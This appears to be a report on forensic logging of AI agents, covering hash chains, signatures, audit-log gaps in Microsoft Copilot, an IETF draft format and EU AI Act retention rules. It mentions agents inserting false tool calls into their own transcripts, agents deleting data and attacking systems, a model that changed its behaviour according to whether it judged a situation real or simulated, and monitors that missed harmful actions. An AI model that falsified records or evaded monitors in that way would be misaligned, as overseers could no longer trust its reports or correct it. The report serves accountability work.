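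Investigators also need the reasoning to replay a run, because it is part of the text the model continues from. The internal research model backed off either 0% or 100% of the time, depending on whether a single statement at the start of its reasoning called the situation simulated or real. If a log omits such passages, a replay may start from different text than the original run did and produce different rates.

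Investigators would benefit from reading a transcript both with and without the reasoning. The Anthropic monitor that would have missed the PyPI incident flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the reasoning was included and about 50% after the researchers removed it. With the internal research model, the reasoning helped. The monitor caught that incident only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it, and the monitor flagged none of the tool calls or their results.

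## What a log can and cannot guarantee

Replaying a run or searching a transcript for the decisive error only works if the transcript is correct. Suppose the online shop's session log records the agent running the cleanup script on the live database at 15:42. The investigator can rely on the log only if it has five properties, and it can have some of them without the others.

| Property | How the shop's log might fail |
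|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent also copied the table somewhere else, and no entry mentions it |
| Correct order | The engineer's approval appears before the deletion, though she gave it afterwards |
| Correct identity | The entry names the agent, but the engineer ran the script herself |
| Protection from later change | Somebody edited the entry the next morning |
| Truth at the moment of entry | The agent's software recorded a reply that the database never sent |

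*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among the claims that operators commonly make. Showing that a log is complete takes different evidence from showing that it is tamper-proof. The usual tools, hash chains and digital signatures, mainly protect a log from later change.

### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, each entry contains a hash of the entry before it. Changing a single character of an entry completely changes its hash. Git's history works this way, so removing the false Copilot tag from 3GPP's commit would change the identifier of every later commit.

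The shop's log might contain the three entries below. The hashes are invented and cut to four characters. Real ones usually have 64.

| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Its own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15:40, the engineer asks the agent to clear old test data | None | 4e1a |
| 2 | 15:42, the agent runs the script on the live database | 4e1a | 9c07 |
| 3 | 15:43, the agent reports that it has finished | 9c07 | d25b |

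If the engineer changes "live database" to "test copy" in entry 2, the entry's hash becomes, say, 71f3, but entry 3 still contains 9c07. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will find that entry 2's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. Deleting entry 2 would also break the chain.

If she controls the whole file, though, she can repair it. She writes 71f3 into entry 3, which changes entry 3's own hash to, say, 08ae, and the forged log is as consistent as the original. A program could do the same to thousands of entries in seconds. She could also delete entry 3, since no later entry contains its hash.

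To prevent this, the latest hash must be stored where she can't change it. If her laptop had sent d25b to an outside auditor at 15:43, the auditor would see that the forged log ends in 08ae instead. One hash is enough, because it depends on every entry before it. A timestamping service can do much the same without seeing the log. It signs the hash together with the time, so she can't pass off a log from the next morning as one from 15:43. Neither method helps if she forges the log before the first hash is sent.

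*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a version that requires a secret key to calculate a valid hash. It reports that the check caught every changed, deleted, reordered or forged entry in 500 trials on ten-entry logs. However, the attacker never had the key, and no trial cut entries off the end.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) keeps the chain on a different machine from the agent, but acknowledges that only an outside copy would expose someone who can rewrite the whole table. Moving the log to another department may not be enough either. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log inside the same trust domain as the agent "does not, by itself, remove the operator from the trust model".

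### Signed entries and signed commits

A valid signature on a log entry shows that someone or something with the secret key signed exactly that text. It doesn't show who composed the text or whether it is true. It also doesn't show when the entry was signed, because whoever has the key can sign an entry with a false date.

Programmers can sign their commits, and GitHub marks a commit as verified if the signature matches a key registered to the account. Signing makes it much harder to commit under somebody else's name, which otherwise takes only a change to Git's settings. But if a programmer has set Git to sign every commit automatically, an agent working on their laptop may produce commits with their valid signature. A key that requires the programmer to touch a device each time would show that they were present, though they might approve a commit without reading it.

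In the Snowflake case, a signature on the original commit would have strengthened the evidence that it came from the named engineer, but would not have helped establish whether an AI model had written the code. Signatures would not have exposed VS Code's false Copilot tags either, because a signature covers the whole commit message, including any mistakes. A squash merge creates a new commit without the original signatures. If someone does the merge on GitHub's website, GitHub normally signs the new commit with its own key, which shows only that GitHub created it.

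Giving the agent its own signing key would separate its entries from Tom's. But if the agent's software holds the key, the software can sign false entries as easily as true ones. Hood (2026) proposes that the platform running the log sign the entries instead, so that an agent cannot forge its own entries. The platform can still only sign entries for actions it detects.

### A draft format for agent logs

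*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format that combines hash chains, signatures and timestamps. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anybody can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif submitted the first version as an individual in March 2026, and the IETF has not endorsed it. The second version, dated August 19, expires on February 19, 2027.

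The IETF has been cautious about the subject more generally. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed a session that would lead to a working group on auditing agents. The document's history shows that the request was declined on July 6.

Each entry in Sharif's format identifies the session, the agent and its version, and gives the time, the type of action and the outcome. Every entry *N* after the first also contains

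prev_hash(*N*) = SHA-256(entry *N* − 1),

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The software first arranges the fields in a fixed form, so that everyone calculates the same hash. The closing entry contains a combined hash for the session, which the operator can store elsewhere. Signatures and outside timestamps are optional. Sharif estimates that hashing and signing an entry takes about 2 milliseconds and that a timestamp takes 50 to 200, so speed should rarely be a reason to leave them out.

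The August version added a field showing whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action. An entry written afterwards can't show that anyone checked the agent's permissions first. But the field could confuse an investigator, because "success" in an entry written beforehand means only that the agent had permission to proceed. The software could also label a late entry as an early one. An outside timestamp would expose this if it were later than the deletion time in the database's own log.

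The required fields in such a log don't include the person or company the agent was working for, so the shop's investigator would not learn that from them. To protect privacy, the format also stores only a hash of what the agent sent to a tool, so the investigator would see that the agent called the database but not what command it sent. Operators can keep the commands in a separate system and use the hash to check whether anybody has changed them. If that copy is gone, the investigator can only guess the command, calculate its hash and see whether it matches the one in the log.

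The format also lets an operator replace an entry with a "tombstone", for example after a privacy request. The tombstone keeps the original entry's hash, so software can accept the rest of the chain. Readers can see that an entry was erased, but they have to trust the operator about the reason.

### Actions that never reached the log

Microsoft 365 Copilot can read a company's files for its employees, and Microsoft's audit log is supposed to record each time it does. On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, noticed that the log sometimes missed one. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he explains that he could cause this by asking Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential files this way with no entry in the audit log.

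Korman came across the flaw while testing a product that used the log. He thinks ordinary requests left gaps in many companies' logs.

Microsoft classified the flaw as "important" and fixed it on August 17. According to Korman, the company told him on August 14 that it had no plans to disclose the problem. It also declined to assign a CVE number, which security teams use to look up known flaws. Microsoft first explained that customers didn't need to install anything, then that the flaw wasn't "critical". Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* (2025) reports that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same issue at a conference in August 2024, a year before the fix.

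The automatically installed fix prevented new gaps in customers' logs but did not fill the old ones. A company investigating a leak from that spring might have cleared an employee because the log showed no access, without knowing that the log could be incomplete. A hash chain would not have detected the gaps, because nobody had changed any of the entries.

A similar problem affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes four kinds of administrative change that left no log entry in tests in August 2025, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. One was removing an agent's login requirement, and another was turning off its conversation logging. Someone with editing rights could have done both, published the agent and extracted its data as an anonymous visitor. Microsoft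 repaired the logging by October 5, but by mid-November two of the four events were missing again in Datadog's tests. In March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

Zhao proves that checking a log more carefully can't reveal actions the agent left out. Suppose an agent sends two emails with a person's approval and a third without, and omits the third from its log. The log is identical to one from an agent that sent only the two approved emails, so nobody can use the log alone to show that every email had approval. Signing the entries or storing their hashes elsewhere doesn't change this.

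The claim is easier to disprove than to prove, because one unapproved email is enough. The claim is false if the company's mail server shows that the third email was sent and a complete list of approvals has no entry for it.

### Logs written by the agent's own software

Most session logs come from the software that runs the agent. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that none of the sixteen agent frameworks they examined kept a record an outsider could check without trusting this software. They then added a hash chain to the coding tool Aider and had Aider keep false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the records were already false when they were hashed.

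Some software loses information without anyone interfering. SWE-agent, a program used in research on coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but did not save the reply or the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 had missing replies, either for this reason or for one other. The rejected calls did no damage, but they might have shown what the agent was trying to do. Among 365 unaltered records from five programs, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

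The agent may also be able to edit the file. Sharif's draft allows agents without an independently verified identity to write their own records, and recommends a separate recorder for other agents. On the engineer's laptop, an agent with permission to change her files could probably change its transcript too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face put false tool calls into some of their transcripts, though apparently only as tests.

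An approval in such a log calls for the same caution. Zhao constructs an example in which an agent emails a document to a journalist after a user apparently clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The company's authorisation server, which issues permissions separately, has no matching approval. The agent's log shows only that its interface recorded a confirmation under the user's account. If the shop's only record of the engineer approving the deletion came from the agent's software, that record would be weaker evidence than an approval recorded by the database.

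When an agent uses borrowed credentials, it can be unclear who acted even if no one has falsified a log. In another of Zhao's examples, the mail server shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the same account. More signatures wouldn't settle which happened, but a mail server record of which program connected might.

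After context compaction, the suspected cause in the OpenClaw inbox case, even an accurate transcript may not show what input the model received. Sharif's format has no event type for compaction. It does have an optional hash of the agent's input, which can confirm that a saved copy is unaltered but can't be used to recover the input if no copy was kept.

### Three places to keep a log

The model's provider is in a better position to check the OpenClaw explanation, because each request from the agent's software must contain the text the model will read. The provider's copy of the last request before the deletions would show whether the instruction not to act was still there.

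| Who keeps the log | What it can show best | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's software | How the instructions, visible reasoning and tool calls fit together | Whether the software left out or invented anything |
| The tool or service | The request that arrived and what it changed | Why the agent made the request, and often whether it was an agent |
| The model provider | The exact text that the model received and produced | Whether the software carried out the model's request, and whether the results it sent back were true |

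*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that users, agents and services each keep records, linked by a shared identifier. A service would record the request it received, regardless of what the agent reported. In the draft's example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user's agent, the booking agency's or the airline's might be at fault, and the linked records could show where the request changed. The shared identifier would also let companies follow a person's activity across services, so the draft suggests encrypting it or using a different one for each service.

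Dai and colleagues tested how much a second log helps. They recorded the traffic between the agent's software and the model, along with the programs that ran and the files that changed, and kept this log where the software couldn't alter it. They then compared it with the software's own log, treating events missing from the software's log as possible omissions and events found only there as possible inventions.

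In 84 runs with rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of the 66 alterations the researchers had made. It found no invented or rewritten material in the 84 unaltered records. Readers without the outside log did much worse on an earlier set of runs. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones, while panels of three people flagged 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. The tasks lasted seven minutes at most and had one honest operator.

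An operator could still falsify the outside log. To check for this, the researchers retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls from those runs, and every copy matched the log exactly. An investigator could do the same only while the provider had its copies.

Two logs can also agree because they contain the same error. In another test, the software changed a failed result to a pass before sending it to the model and saving it. The log of model traffic therefore agreed with the software's own log, and both were wrong. The record of programs that had run showed the failure in all 11 runs where one had occurred. Agreement is good evidence when the logs received the information separately, but much weaker evidence when one got it from the other.

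Suppose the shop suspects that the engineer deleted the table by hand and then edited the transcript to blame the agent. The provider's log should contain the model's request to run the script, followed by the reply her laptop passed on from the database. She could have edited her own transcript the next morning, but not the provider's copy. If the database log also shows the deletion at 15:42, she would have had to plan the deception before the deletion, for example by sending the model a false reply while she deleted the table herself.

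Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that their design fails if everyone who keeps a record colludes, or if a service refuses to record what happened. The shop's three logs are also limited because they would match even if the engineer had deliberately worded her request to make the agent delete the table.

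## Rules and proposals for keeping agent records

The shop's investigator can compare the engineer's transcript with the database log and the model provider's copy only if somebody has kept all three. The EU's AI Act does not require anyone to keep these records for an ordinary coding agent, because its logging rules cover only "high-risk" systems. The EU has also postponed those rules until at least December 2027. Researchers have proposed rules that would cover more agents and more kinds of record, but companies are not required to follow them.

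| Rule or proposal | Who keeps records | What they record | For how long | Who may see them | If they are missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Events, logged automatically | At least six months | Regulators | Fines |
| Ezell and colleagues | Developers and deployers | Inputs and outputs of every component, updates, use of tools | A standard period, longer for risky uses | Investigators, on request | No penalty |
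| Singapore Consensus | Developers, deployers and whoever coordinates several agents | Inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning | No period given | Users and "authorised parties" | No penalty |
| Pustozerova and colleagues | Whoever has to report an incident | Every step that led to it, with the agent's memory and permissions | Left for further research | Depends on the purpose of the report | No penalty |

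### Which agents the AI Act covers

Most of the Act's duties fall on providers, which put AI systems on the market under their own names, and deployers, which use them professionally. Most operators who run agents for work are therefore deployers. The anonymous person behind the matplotlib attack might not be one, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. *Article 19*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Each has to keep only the logs under its control. If the shop's agent were high-risk, the shop would have to keep the transcript on the work laptop, and the agent's provider would have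 to keep whatever reached its own servers. For a breach, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The articles are vague about what a log must contain. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the articles name no fields for tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or delegation. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must identify the humans who checked a match. For other systems, the article requires a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose. A regulator could take that to include an agent's tool calls, but a company could argue that it requires much less.

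Many agents fall outside these rules. According to the National Law Review, stand-alone high-risk systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants is probably high-risk, but the shop's coding agent is not. Amazon's Kiro comes closer to qualifying because the Act's list includes critical digital infrastructure, though it covers only AI that serves as a safety component in running that infrastructure. In July 2026, the European Union narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude systems used solely for purposes such as automation or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

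The same amendments name "Agentic AI" only in a list of technologies that helps show which bodies are competent to assess which systems. Being on the list doesn't make an agent high-risk. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* noted that the Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft that month.

The amendments also delayed Articles 12, 19 and 26, which would have applied from August 2, 2026. The articles now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by then needs to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Developers replace the models inside their agents every few months, so whether an agent already on the market must comply will often depend on whether a new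 model counts as a significant change.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 obliges providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the time limits, which run from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

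- 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents

A company may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

The EU postponed the logging rules but not Article 73, which has formally applied since August 2, 2026, the Act's general starting date under Article 113. However, Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them were also postponed, so it is doubtful that any company has a duty to report yet.

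Even when the duty takes full effect, the time limit will not start until a company becomes aware of an incident, which may never happen if it doesn't search its transcripts. Anthropic would not have been late in reporting its January break-in, because nobody there knew about it until August. An attacker can also compromise an agent without triggering the duty if none of the listed harms follows, as Pustozerova and colleagues note.

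After reporting, the provider must investigate, and it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. AI Investigations notes that Article 73 prescribes no method for the investigation, and that nobody has set a standard for preserving an agent's session or the text it was working from when it failed. Stopping an agent can destroy that evidence, so the site advises responders to revoke the agent's credentials first, then disconnect it, then suspend it, and to shut it down only if those steps fail. The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on the article by August 2, 2025. The Commission published a draft that September, and its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* invited comments until November 7.

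The Commission's AI Office usually supervises an AI system when the same company makes both the system and its underlying model, as Anthropic does with Claude Code. Under the July amendments, the office can order a company to keep any data and documents the office needs to check compliance. Its inspectors can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and ask staff for explanations. They could use these powers to get the kind of evidence that was missing from the agents' transcripts in the OpenAI case, such as the messages between the staff who let the tests continue. A company that refuses an inspection risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

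These powers would be of limited use to a victim. The office may use what it collects only to enforce the Act, so the shop could not count on getting the records for a lawsuit. An order to retain data also can't bring back a log the company has already deleted. The office has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, but the company has to keep the logs for only six months.

### Missing evidence in a lawsuit

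Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, withholding a record can count against a company in court. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. If a claimant presents enough facts to make a claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The claimant still has to show the damage and, in most cases, that the defect caused it.

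However, the manufacturer has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal. If it routinely deletes logs after 30 days, it may have nothing to disclose, and the presumption might not apply. Companies could therefore benefit from keeping logs only briefly. Another presumption partly offsets this, because a court also presumes a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logging functions. A high-risk agent without logging might breach such a requirement once Article 12 applies, but the shop's coding agent would not, since no law requires it to keep a log.

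The shop could not claim under the directive anyway, because only individuals can, and the directive covers lost data only if nobody used the data professionally. Someone whose home assistant deleted family photographs would have a better case.

### Thirty days, six months and the actual delays

Six months is much longer than the 30-day default for both Anthropic's commercial customers and Claude Code's local transcripts. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept material for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. That exception would not help the shop, whose engineer broke none of Anthropic's rules.

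Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even six months may be too short to recognise an attack that builds up gradually. Several of the cases described above took that long or nearly so to recognise, even though no attacker was trying to hide anything.

| Record an investigator would want | Delay before anyone outside knew to look | Kept under a 30-day rule? | Kept under a six-month rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
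| The shop's session log (invented case) | One day | Yes | Yes |
| The run that sent a false tip to Philadelphia | Eleven weeks | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6's attack of January 2026 | About seven months | No | No |
| The Snowflake engineer's session, if there was one | Almost a year | No | No |

The six-month rule would not have applied to any of these agents. The real cases are also a poor sample, because someone eventually noticed the harm in each. The delay is longer where nobody has noticed it yet.

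Keeping every record for years would conflict with data protection law, which generally forbids companies to hold personal data longer than they need it. That law overrides Articles 19 and 26 where they conflict. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes the six months as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. A company that wanted to keep its agents' logs for two years would probably have to justify the extra eighteen months separately.

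Ezell and colleagues instead propose varying how long companies keep complete logs. Companies would keep them for a standard period, and extend it if an investigation began. The period would be longer from the start for agents doing riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions or buying things through a user's account. This would probably have preserved the records of Anthropic's hacking tests, but might not have preserved those from the Philadelphia run, since filling in web forms doesn't sound dangerous.

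Some business customers have agreements under which the model provider keeps no data. Ezell and colleagues accept that this may make a full investigation impossible, but suggest that strict conditions for getting such an agreement could reduce misuse. Vetting customers may well keep out criminals, but it does much less to prevent accidents, such as a respectable company's agent deleting the wrong database table.

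### What the proposals would add

Ezell and colleagues propose that a company's incident report include the logs, with sensitive parts removed, and links to archived copies of the tools' public documentation, since the pages may have changed after the incident. The company would keep the complete logs in case investigators ask for them, along with details such as what was in a shopping cart before and after the agent used it. Investigators who needed the model itself could work with it at the developer's offices or through a special interface.

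In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) divide the work among three parties:

- *Agent developers* build the logging. It should capture inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans that the agent rejected, and let users inspect what the agent did for them.
- *Deployers* adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs and make alterations detectable.
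- *Whoever runs the orchestration layer*, the software that coordinates several agents, keeps the records consistent across agents and companies.

This would have helped the online shop a lot. As the deployer, it would have had to protect the transcript, which in practice means keeping a copy somewhere other than the engineer's laptop. It is less clear how the third duty would work when agents organise themselves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through a message board they had improvised. OpenAI ran all of them and could have taken on the duty, but if they had belonged to five companies, no company would clearly have been in charge of the board.

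Bengio and colleagues write that regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. That seems optimistic, because Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logging but doesn't mention tamper evidence. The Chinese documents they cite call for logs of system and user activity and for a "complete operational log audit mechanism", which doesn't settle whether the logs must be tamper-evident either.

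Of these proposals, the one by Pustozerova and colleagues, from September 2026, would require the most detailed reports. An agent's failure can develop over hundreds of steps, whereas an ordinary AI system may fail in a single exchange, so the researchers want reports to describe the agent's *trajectory*, the whole path to the incident. For each stage, the record would include the text the model received, what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, and where outside data came from.

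They also want reports to compare the tools available to the agent with the tools it used, and its intended autonomy with its autonomy in practice. For instance, the shop might have set up its agent to ask before deleting anything, and the engineer might have turned that setting off.

Nobody has tried the scheme on a real incident. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which items should be compulsory and how much activity before and after an incident a company would have to log. They designed the scheme for attacks on agents, but suggest it could also describe incidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, where the agents caused the harm.

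### Identifiers for agents

A detailed log is less useful if it can't show which agent it belongs to. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose giving an identifier to each *instance* of a system, such as a single chat session, instead of only to the product or the model. Anyone dealing with an agent could then use its identifier to look up information about the agent. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most worthwhile where an agent can have large effects, for example by making payments or contacting people.

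Under the Singapore Consensus, the credentials that show who authorised an agent would expire, and the agent could not pass them on. Deployers would have to renew them when the underlying model changed. Agents that software creates and shuts down within a few minutes would need temporary credentials.

Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests to websites, as shopping agents do under Visa's scheme. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates.

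A signature would help in cases like the false tip in Philadelphia. If the model had signed its request and the tip site had checked the signature, the police could have learned within minutes that the message came from an AI company's software.

Identifiers would help less in the shop's case, because the agent logged in with the engineer's password. The database would have to block agents from logging in with passwords, which would require detecting that they were agents. The person behind the matplotlib attack could have left the identifier out. GitHub might require one from every agent, but an agent without one could pose as a human. Even a genuine identifier can be traced to an operator only if someone has verified and recorded the operator's name.

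### Disclosure rules for code

Programmers have begun to replace the co-author tag, which caused trouble in the Snowflake case. Under the rules of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, contributors who use AI should add an "Assisted-by" line that names the tool and the model version. Only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. That person takes responsibility for the whole contribution, including what the AI wrote.

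Under Agent Trace, a draft specification that the makers of Cursor published in January 2026, the coding tool writes a separate record that marks ranges of lines of code as the work of a human, an AI, both or an unknown contributor. The record can also name the model and link to the conversation that produced the code.

| Fault of co-author tags | Does the Linux rule mend it? | Does Agent Trace mend it? |
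|---|---|---|
| The tag covers a whole commit | No | Yes |
| A squash merge gathers everyone's tags | No | Only if the software carries the records over |
| The tag often omits the model's version | Yes | Yes, if the tool records it |
| The tag makes the AI look answerable for the code | Yes | No |
| People can leave the tag out | No | No |
| Faulty software can add a false tag | No | No |

In the example of Maria and Tom, Agent Trace could show that Tom had typed line 12 of `cleanup.sh` himself and that Copilot had worked only on `backup.sh`. But each record refers to a particular version of the code, and a squash merge creates a new version. Unless the software updates the record, the investigator must again look for the original commits. The link to the conversation is also useful only as long as somebody keeps the conversation.

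If Snowflake had followed the kernel's rule, Wiz and GitHub could still have argued about whether the engineer or an AI tool wrote the unsafe line, but a named person would have accepted responsibility for it in advance. The rule depends on contributors being honest, though, because a commit that breaks it by hiding the use of AI looks the same as one written without AI.

### Objections to keeping the records

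A full transcript contains much more than an investigator needs, and all of it is exposed if the log is stolen. The shop's transcript might include the engineer's password, customers' addresses and anything else the agent opened. Google warns, in guidance cited by Bengio and colleagues, that logs become a target for attackers and need their own protection.

Redaction is the usual way to protect the people and companies that appear in these records. Ezell and colleagues would remove sensitive material from the report and replace users' names in the stored logs with anonymous identifiers. Somebody would still need to be able to match the identifiers to the names, or the log could no longer show who had set the agent to work. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that standard reports use broad categories instead of written accounts, so that no report describes a recognisable company. Broad categories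 protect people, but they can also remove the cause of the harm from the report. For example, "the settings file did not label the live database" might become "wrong use of a tool", from which other companies would learn little.

Pustozerova and colleagues also describe ways to abuse the reports. An attacker might cause an incident to force the victim to disclose confidential information. Even if authorities published only totals, a competitor could submit fake reports and infer details of the real ones from how the totals changed. Both risks are reasons to disclose less, but neither is an argument against storing the evidence securely.

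The transcript also records an employee at work. It would show the shop's managers what the engineer asked, how long she took and how often she got something wrong. A company that began keeping transcripts in case of accidents could end up using them in performance reviews. The AI Act offers some protection because it classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk, but it wouldn't stop a manager from reading the transcripts without using AI.

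Sealed storage might help. The shop could encrypt the transcripts and give the key to an outside party, who would release it only after an incident. But somebody would have to know about the incident first. Because Anthropic could search its own transcripts freely, it found victims who had noticed nothing, which it couldn't have done if the transcripts had been sealed. One compromise would be to let software scan them for warning signs and open only those it flags. In Anthropic's large search, the first pass flagged just under 2%, so nearly all the transcripts could have stayed sealed.

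Companies also object to the cost. Ezell and colleagues name storage costs as one reason for short retention periods, and Pustozerova and colleagues add the cost of processing, but neither paper gives figures. Reading the logs may well cost more than storing them. The outside investigators at OpenAI put the cost of having AI agents read about 1,200 transcripts at roughly $400,000. Unlike storage costs, most of that expense arises only when something has gone wrong.

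Trade secrets are harder to protect by redaction because the investigator may need the secret itself, such as the developer's standing instructions to the model. Both the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive therefore allow for confidential disclosure. Ezell and colleagues note that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse what they see, and that the public can't check their conclusions. The AI Office can bring in independent experts to help with the analysis. To make up for the lack of public scrutiny, Ezell and colleagues suggest publishing part of the data or reporting regularly to an oversight body.

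Complete logs can be used as evidence against the company that keeps them. Ezell and colleagues think uncertainty about liability already discourages companies from documenting incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation as a model for avoiding this. The law there requires people to report safety problems but generally doesn't punish them for honest mistakes, and authorities remove identifying details from the reports.

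That arrangement works well for preventing future accidents, because a report without names could still persuade other companies to label their live databases. But a customer seeking compensation would need the names, and therefore access to the full log the company kept.
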